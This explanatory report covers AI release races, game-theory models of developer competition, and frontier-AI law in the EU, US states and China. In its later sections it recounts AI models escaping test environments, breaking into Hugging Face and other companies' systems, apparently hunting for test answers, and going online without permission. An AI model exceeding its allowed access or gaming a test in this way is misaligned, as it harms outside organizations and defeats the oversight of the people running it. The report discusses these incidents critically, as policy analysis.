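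Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more risk. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the industry's resources, more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

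More money can help or hurt in this model. It always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they can afford to spend on both speed and safety. That might be a reason to let AI companies merge, but Choi and colleagues warn that if users rely on a few models, one flaw could disrupt banks, hospitals and others at once.

### When the most optimistic company decides

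Companies could release too many dangerous models even if none cared about profit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take an action that affects the whole group. Each member estimates the action's value, and the one with the highest estimate effectively decides for everyone.

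Suppose several labs have the same dangerous model, and publishing its weights would have a true value of −1. Each lab's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab would wrongly conclude that publication is beneficial about 16% of the time. With four labs, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With ten, it is 82%.

A lab can allow for this by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two decision-makers to 1 with four. The labs could also pool their estimates. If the four labs' errors were independent and they followed their average estimate, they would publish by mistake only about 2% of the time. Labs that use similar tests probably share many errors, so extra labs add less danger than the formula implies, but pooling also helps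 less.

The curse applies most directly to open-weight models, because once one developer publishes a model, it is available whatever the others decide. When a company releases a closed model, the others can still withhold theirs, though they can more easily argue that releasing them would add little risk.

Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse problem. If every member of a group can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will block too many good ideas. Requiring every developer to approve every release would therefore be a poor solution. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their advice to defer to the group. That is a good reason not to apply the advice to ordinary inventions, but a weaker reason to reject it for a model that could cause a catastrophe,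 since many successful inventions might not make up for one such mistake.

### Standards, waiting periods and promises

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the release date itself. Qi, its only author and a researcher at the University of Michigan, calls the preprint "preliminary and incomplete". Some of its conclusions hold, but others don't follow from the model.

In Qi's numerical example, two firms each develop an AI model that becomes better and safer with time, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. Without a rival, a firm would release at time 2.40 (in arbitrary units), close to society's best date of 2.64. With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38, the earliest moment at which leading with 70% of the market is as profitable as following later with 30%. The model's quality is then 0.32 instead of 0.93, on a scale from 0 to 1.

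In this example, fear of coming second brings the release date forward far more than indifference to public harm does. Even a tax equal to the harm moves the release only to 0.78. These numbers are illustrative, and greater public harm could change the balance.

Qi concludes that both firms release at time 0.38, but this contradicts the model's payoffs. If one firm releases then, the other earns about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so it should wait. The model therefore predicts one early release and one much later, rather than the clusters of releases that Qi cites as confirmation.

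The result on minimum safety standards is sound. If neither firm may release a model with quality below 0.93, neither can gain by releasing earlier, and both release on the date that is best for society. A regulator would still need to know where to set the standard and how to measure quality. Qi also assumes that a better model is always a safer one. Better models may make fewer factual errors, but a model that becomes better at hacking can become more dangerous.

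Qi claims that mandatory waiting periods make released models worse. Under such a rule, a firm has to announce its model, stop developing it and wait for a period Δ before release. Qi argues that firms would announce exactly Δ earlier, so the public would get a less developed model on the same date as before.

The proof contains an error. The wait multiplies the payoff from leading and the payoff from following by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), where r is the discount rate. The factor cancels when a firm compares the two, so the firms announce at 0.38, just as they would without a waiting period. The public gets a model of the same quality, but later. A waiting period could still do harm in practice, for example if it kept a company from fixing a flaw it had just found, but the preprint doesn't prove that waiting periods make models worse. Qi accepts that a delay would improve quality if firms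 could keep working on the model while they waited.

Qi argues that firms can sustain a delay if they promise it publicly and others can detect and punish a breach. Each firm would earn 0.36 by sharing the market at 2.40, compared with 0.21 in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that one firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its rivals to slow down. But Qi's proof assumes that a firm that has promised to wait cannot release early, so it shows that a binding promise would be valuable but not how a company could make one. Anthropic's old promise to pause, for example, ended when the company rewrote its policy.

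### Ten small additions

Marginal risks that look acceptable one at a time can compound quickly. Suppose a rule allows each release to raise the existing risk by up to 10%. Ten releases that each use the full allowance would follow the rule and still multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, taking a danger of 1 in 1,000 to 2.6 in 1,000.

Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. Four developers working at that pace would produce ten releases in about half a year. After twenty releases, the risk would be 6.7 times as high as at the start.

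Comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some of their thresholds, stops increases in risk from compounding. But if ten companies may each add 10% to the original risk, the total still doubles, so companies also need to share one limit on added risk. The actual total could be lower, because many releases add almost nothing and defenders can use new models to remove old dangers. A shared limit would at least make someone check whether that is happening.

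### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The clearest example of companies releasing models close together is from November 2025. Qi lists xAI's Grok 4.1 on November 17, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in stages from the 12th to the 24th. Qi calls these four releases in six days, although the dates span nearly two weeks. Qi reports that in December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" after Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from other planned products to respond faster.

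The "Code Red" is better evidence of competitive pressure than the cluster of releases, because Altman changed the company's plans in response to a particular rival. The release dates alone don't show whether four companies released models in the same fortnight because they were watching each other, because they had received similar chips at similar times, or because they wanted to launch before the holidays.

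The evidence that competition has shortened testing is weaker. Qi cites unnamed industry sources who said that companies released models after holding them back only briefly, and overruled employees who had asked for delays. If that is accurate, competition did affect testing, but outsiders can't tell how much more time the employees wanted or what they expected to find.

The gaps between releases have also shrunk. By Qi's count, 29 months passed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and four between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that. Shorter gaps don't necessarily mean shorter testing, because a company can test one model while training another. Automated tests may also do in a day what once took a team weeks, and smaller improvements may need less checking.

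A company can have financial reasons to release a model quickly even when no rival is about to launch. Suppose it spends $600 million on training a model that competitors will overtake in six months. Each month of delay uses up a sixth of the time it has to earn that money back, or $100 million of the cost. A company that has committed to years of payments for computing power has another reason to start selling, because it owes the money whether or not it releases the model. But a shortage of computing power can delay a release, because a popular model needs many chips to serve its users. A company's spending commitments alone therefore don't show whether it released a model too early.

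Choi and colleagues describe several advantages of being first. Early users provide data that improves the model, and they may find it inconvenient to switch later. A better model also helps its developer build the next one. A company can get that last advantage just by using the model internally, so competition may speed up internal use even when it doesn't speed up public release.

Companies have also held back to their own disadvantage. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* on the conservative site RedState, reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September. A month earlier, OpenAI had paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic gave up time more directly by delaying its next model. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A reader's comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares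 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety.

These cases count against the simplest race models, in which closely matched rivals keep cutting precautions, but they don't show that the companies put the public's interest first. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to avoid another breach, and a company that scraps a model over safety concerns may also have doubted that it would sell. Anthropic could expect customers and governments to reward caution, and it might have lost more from a theft of its weights than from a six-week delay.

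Hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. This looks like the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict, in which one company's caution makes it easier for others to slow down, but OpenAI may have been moving in this direction anyway. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "I really hope Google crushes them", notes that OpenAI had published a new safety framework on November 18, twelve days before the essay. Amodei also acknowledges in his footnotes that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. In addition, a company gives up much less by proposing principles than by accepting a delay.

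Most of the online commenters InfoQ quotes were hostile. One accused both companies of using public fear to become protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open models and China. The commenter gave no evidence, but a company could have that motive. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less sinister explanation in UChicago News: firms may want common rules so that they don't have to sacrifice safety to keep up. Companies with either motive might ask for the same law, but they would probably disagree about a rule that slowed the leaders and left new competitors alone.

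Better records would settle some of these questions. If companies published the dates when training ended and each major test began, outsiders could check whether a company tests for less time when a rival is about to launch. They could also see whether employees had asked for more time, if companies recorded those requests and let an auditor read them. To judge whether a release came too early for society, they would still need to estimate how much risk the extra testing would have removed.

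## What the law requires before a release

Several laws now require developers to write down how they test a frontier model and why they consider it safe enough to release. None of the EU or US state laws requires them to get permission first. China's rules for public AI services come closest to requiring a license, but they mostly concern what a chatbot may say.

| Law | Whom it covers | Duties before release | Who checks | Power to block or withdraw | Maximum fine |
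|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, secure the model | European AI Office | Yes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (since January 1, 2026) | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on the model | Attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | No | $1 million per violation |
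| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue limit | Much the same as in California, plus registration | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (since August 2023) | Services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Depends on other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law |

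Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. No US federal statute imposes comparable duties, though the federal government used other measures in 2026, including export controls and Executive Order 14409.

### Following one's own plan

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses and how it protects the model's weights. By the day it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Giving the model to selected partners counts as a release unless the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it.

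The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. In principle, a developer could comply by publishing and following a framework that allows a release with a 1 in 10 chance of such an incident. Aircraft makers don't have this freedom, because aviation authorities decide how rare a fatal failure has to be.

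SB 53 therefore requires companies to disclose a plan and follow it, but doesn't set a level of safety they must reach. Just Security makes the same point about the California and New York laws, neither of which lets a regulator halt a release or demand particular safeguards.

A duty to follow one's own plan still has some force, because a California developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law, whereas a company that ignores a voluntary framework like those of Anthropic and OpenAI faces no fine. But the developer also writes the framework it must follow. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which were missing. OpenAI answered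 that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

A developer can also change the plan. Under SB 53 it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could loosen a rule, release a model and tell the public afterward.

The California law is stricter about marginal risk than most of the companies' own policies. It exempts dangerous information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the source isn't an AI model of the same general kind. A developer can't claim this exemption just because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same answer.

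The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This safety standard was vague, but it would have let a court decide that a company's own plan was not good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Sources disagree about when she signed it because she signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, which is the date Just Security gives. The final law is still stricter than California's in one respect, since developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

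*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor can catch a company that ignores its own framework, which no outsider can reliably do today. But an auditor who checks only for compliance has no grounds to object to a framework that permits too much.

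### The European rule without a number

The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce severe risks as well as describe them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose systemic risk, which includes serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Foreign companies must comply if they offer a model in the EU, and open-weight models that pose systemic risk are not exempt. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply.

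The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the central provision, lists what these developers must do. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article doesn't set a limit on how much risk may remain.

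A Code of Practice gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but a company that stays out has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, which sets out roughly this sequence:

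1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold.
2. It completes a safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release.
3. It assesses the model's risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses them again.
4. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed report that justifies the decision.

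The AI Office does not have to approve the report. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends a shorter one, so officials could receive the complete case for a model's safety three weeks after the public starts using it.

Just Security argues that EU law essentially leaves each company to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Much of the Code supports this. A signatory defines its own risk tiers, chooses which are acceptable and may express its risk estimate with a word such as "moderate". Two companies could reach opposite conclusions about identical models and both follow the Code.

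But the company's freedom has limits. Its tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. It must leave a safety margin in case tests miss an ability or safeguards fail. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, so that officials can check for them later. If it finds the risk unacceptable by its own standard, it may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

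The Commission can also disagree with the company. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states in its objectives that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If officials evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", they can call for further safeguards. So the claim is wrong about who can make the final decision, although the company does decide first. Just Security published its analysis in April, before the Commission could enforce these rules. Without a numerical limit, though, a developer can't know in advance what the Commission would reject, and the Commission would have to defend its judgment in court.

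The Code also allows some arguments from marginal risk. A developer does not have to follow the Code's security rules for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As more capable open-weight models appear, a company could lawfully drop protections next year that the Code requires today.

Neither the Code nor the state laws require a developer to compare a model's benefits with its risks. The Code's report has a section on reasons for proceeding, but that section covers why the risks are acceptable. A company that withholds a valuable medical model for no good reason breaks none of these laws.

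### Who could stop a launch in Europe

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that doesn't comply with the request can face a fine under Article 101 of the Act. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing information or blocking an evaluation is also "finable on its own".

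Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, officials evaluating a model can demand its weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the officials are testing. In urgent cases, they can order a developer not to make a model available before they open formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

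This is the closest thing in EU law to a power to stop a launch, but it may be open to challenge. The Act provides for requests to restrict or withdraw a model, while the regulation, which cites the Act's articles on evaluations and fines as its legal basis, provides for orders. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that lawmakers did not grant. An order would also apply only to the EU market.

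The size of the fine matters too. In the earlier example, a company that skipped two months of testing to beat a competitor could expect to gain $150 million. If the company had annual sales of $40 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, and a 12.5% chance of paying it would cancel the gain. A $1 million fine in California would cancel less than 1% of the gain even if the company were certain to pay it. Both comparisons assume the early release breaks the law, which in California it might not.

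The AI Office will probably use these powers slowly. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to a law firm's briefing (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The unit that evaluates models is also small, with 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years.

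### China's pass marks

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without registering under them. If it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots, it must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The regulator treats registration as a condition for launch, which makes it a de facto license, although the measures don't call it one.

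Chinese regulators also use numerical pass marks. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a 2024 technical document that later became the basis for a national standard, tells companies to test a model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. The last requirement is unusual because it limits excessive caution.

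This is a duty to meet a set level of safety, but mostly for harms that are not catastrophic. The document's 31 risks include political content, discrimination, violations of privacy and unfair business practices. On weapons and loss of control, it offers general advice but no pass mark. The percentages it sets for other risks would be far too lenient for catastrophic ones. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

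### Models that have not been released

Several models have escaped from tests. An OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, an Anthropic model broke into three organizations, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies, partly by guessing passwords. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such cases.

The companies have a good argument based on the Act's text. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, cites two exclusions. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts such research from the Act entirely. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", built around when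 a company puts something on the market.

Article 2(8) has an exception for tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape from a laboratory that leads to a break-in at a real company doesn't fit that definition well.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training ends. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk.

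These provisions are easiest to reconcile for a model that the company eventually sells. The Commission can then ask how the company managed the risks during development, and penalize poor answers. For a model that never reaches the market, it is hard to argue that the exclusions don't apply, and the Commission's interpretation would leave them with very little to exclude. The exclusions should not apply when a company tests a model it already sells, because that testing takes place after the model has reached the market. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle these questions.

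If the companies are right, a developer could keep its most dangerous model for internal use and avoid the strictest EU rules indefinitely. California's law is clearer about internal use. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from it, and the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But the state can't order the developer to stop using the model.

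### Enforcement so far

Before August, the Commission depended largely on persuasion. It spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses.

The first known lapse in reporting followed an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required, as the Commission has acknowledged. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Act did require a report, the duty to report must cover at least some incidents during testing, which supports the Commission's broader reading.

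In October, the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether those models run in environments they can't escape.

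Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. Those people said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

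An investigation would test the research exclusions, but it might do little about the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. The Commission also has to consider how the US government might react. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs.

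## The argument that companies set the pace

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, though no US law required it to. Just Security argued that people could feel relieved by the decision but should not feel protected. The public's safety depended on the judgment of a few executives whom it had not chosen and could not replace.

That argument supports a broader claim, that companies and not governments determine how fast powerful AI reaches the world. In full, the claim has five steps:

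1. A company may release a model unless someone forbids it.
2. Only the developer knows what its next model can do and when it will be ready.
3. The developer uses the model internally before any outsider sees it.
4. Other companies copy the leading developers' practices, which become the norm.
5. Lawmakers then write the norm into law, so even the rules for companies come from the companies.

If all five steps hold, governments mostly ratify what companies have already decided. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

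### Permission by default

The statutes largely support the claim that release is allowed unless someone forbids it, with China's registration rules as the main exception. In the United States, however, officials have chosen this arrangement more than once. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report their largest training runs, and the Trump administration rescinded it. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required safety evaluations and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Congress has let bills on frontier models stall in committee. In March 2026, according to Just Security, the administration published a policy framework meant to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier development and to override state rules. Companies were free to set their own release dates largely because governments that could have interfered chose not to.

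Just Security wrote in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos. Two months later, the US government forced Fable 5 offline without a statute written for that purpose. So the government can sometimes forbid a release even when no law requires the company to ask permission first.

Whether approval is the default still matters because it determines who gains from delay. If a company needs approval before release, as a drug maker does, a slow official holds up the product. Otherwise, the company can launch on schedule unless an official finds a legal basis, gathers evidence and acts in time.

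### What outsiders can find out

Developers themselves say that outsiders know too little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* begins from the premise that the world can't see what is happening inside those labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because the evidence is inside the companies.

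Some companies have given outsiders access to their internal models and data. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR then studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks from mid-August and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

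But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from using the information, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and indicate what was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

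Even a redacted report can be useful. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. On November 6, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted version. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Cotra reached this conclusion before Anthropic announced it, but only because Anthropic had invited METR in.

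Developers know more than anyone else about their next model and largely control what others can learn about it, but they sometimes misjudge it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and said it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

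### Inside the company

The argument is strongest for companies' internal use of AI. According to the companies' own figures, AI models now do a substantial part of the research that produces their successors.

| Company and measure | Earlier in 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
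| OpenAI: tasks of four to eight hours that agents complete unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| OpenAI: days of agent work for each day of human work | Under 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) |

Campbell (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. The success rates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the hours in those rows are the time a person would need.

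The last row shows how long OpenAI's agents ran, not how much useful work they produced, and an agent can spend hours on a bad idea. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) but described it as more than three days of research output for every human day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the source of the measurement, also found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system.

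The figures make the period before release more important, though they don't show that AI has taken over research. If outsiders get each model six weeks after a company's staff do, and the company now improves its models twice as fast as it did a year ago, those six weeks contain as much progress as twelve weeks did then. The public falls further behind even though the delay is still six weeks.

Internal use can also directly harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never intended to release, could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards to find the limits of their ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it the week before OpenAI (2026)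 identified its own models as the cause.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's August technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In the July breach, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of software. They also got into OpenAI's systems. According to the report, the unreleased prototype was the main driver of the intrusion.

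A pre-release review would not have caught that prototype, because no release was planned. After the incident, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so the problem was not limited to one careless lab.

OpenAI then slowed down, but its figures show how limited such a slowdown can be. It paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, and on August 7 it placed tighter restrictions on Astra. Over the next week, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power in the workloads that OpenAI analyzed, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. Because Astra had accounted for roughly a quarter of the total, overall use fell by only about 2%. The restrictions achieved their purpose, which was to make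 work on Astra safer, but a regulator who wanted to slow the whole company would have to do more than restrict its most dangerous model.

### How a company document became a legal duty

The published safety framework shows how a practice can pass from one company to the law:

- **September 2023.** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **December 2023 to May 2024.** OpenAI and then Google DeepMind publish frameworks of their own.
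- **May 2024.** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks.
- **July 2025.** The EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to write one.
- **September 2025.** California makes publication compulsory for large developers, from January 2026.
- **January 2027.** Similar duties take effect in New York and Illinois.

One company's voluntary document became a legal duty in California in a little over two years. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal law come next, through what it calls "reverse federalism", in which the states work out a common set of rules and Congress then adopts it for the whole country.

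The British and South Korean governments, however, organized the Seoul summit, and this official pressure helped make the practice common across the industry before any legislature required it. Lawmakers also added measures that companies had not generally accepted, such as fines, deadlines for reporting incidents and, in Illinois, annual outside audits.

The companies' influence is clearest in the decisions the laws leave to them. Less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause from its policy. It could do so because SB 53 requires a framework but not that promise. New York's bill would have gone further by banning unreasonably risky releases, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Lawmakers have found it easier to require what the leading companies already do than to decide how much risk to allow.

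Legislators may have had an innocent reason for copying developers' practices. In 2023 nobody had much experience managing severe risks from frontier models, and the developers' documents described practices that companies could demonstrably carry out. Copying a workable practice can be a sensible way to begin, but it becomes a problem when the copied rule also limits what is debated, for example when a developer treats publishing a plan as proof that the plan is good enough.

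### Who else affects the pace

Developers depend on resources that governments can restrict. Just Security calls computing power the most promising means of control, because only a handful of firms, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, produce the specialized chips it requires. The US government already uses export controls to slow China's progress. Data centers also need land, permits and large amounts of electricity, and by the autumn of 2026 they had become an issue in major election campaigns.

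Governments also buy AI, and they can threaten their suppliers. In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic were in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. But officials don't always use their influence to slow AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

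These powers affect some decisions much more than others. Chips and electricity limit how large a model a company can train and how many customers it can serve. Within those limits, the company chooses when to launch the model and what its staff may do with it beforehand. A government contract can give officials early access, but it doesn't by itself let them influence who else gets access.

Customers and investors also constrain a developer. Customers can move to a competitor with a better or cheaper model, which gives managers a reason to hurry. Investors can make a company more open, because a firm that sells shares has to disclose serious risks to them. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged in a securities filing that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. So managers have less freedom than the phrase "companies set the pace" implies. However, most of the people who would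 suffer in a catastrophe are neither customers nor investors, and those two groups don't represent them.

### Why a private decision might be better

A defender of the present arrangement can argue that companies should largely set the pace, as they do now, because the developer has the test results, the engineers who understand them and the ability to change a plan within hours. A government official would have less information and take longer to decide, and might block a useful medical model because nobody is blamed when a cure is delayed.

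The events at OpenAI and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report weaken but don't refute the claim about developers' knowledge. Developers make mistakes, but a government office with a few dozen staff would probably make more if it had to judge every model without help. However, developers' expertise can't settle how much risk other people should bear. An engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance that a bridge will collapse, but that doesn't entitle the engineer to decide what chance is acceptable to everyone who drives across it.

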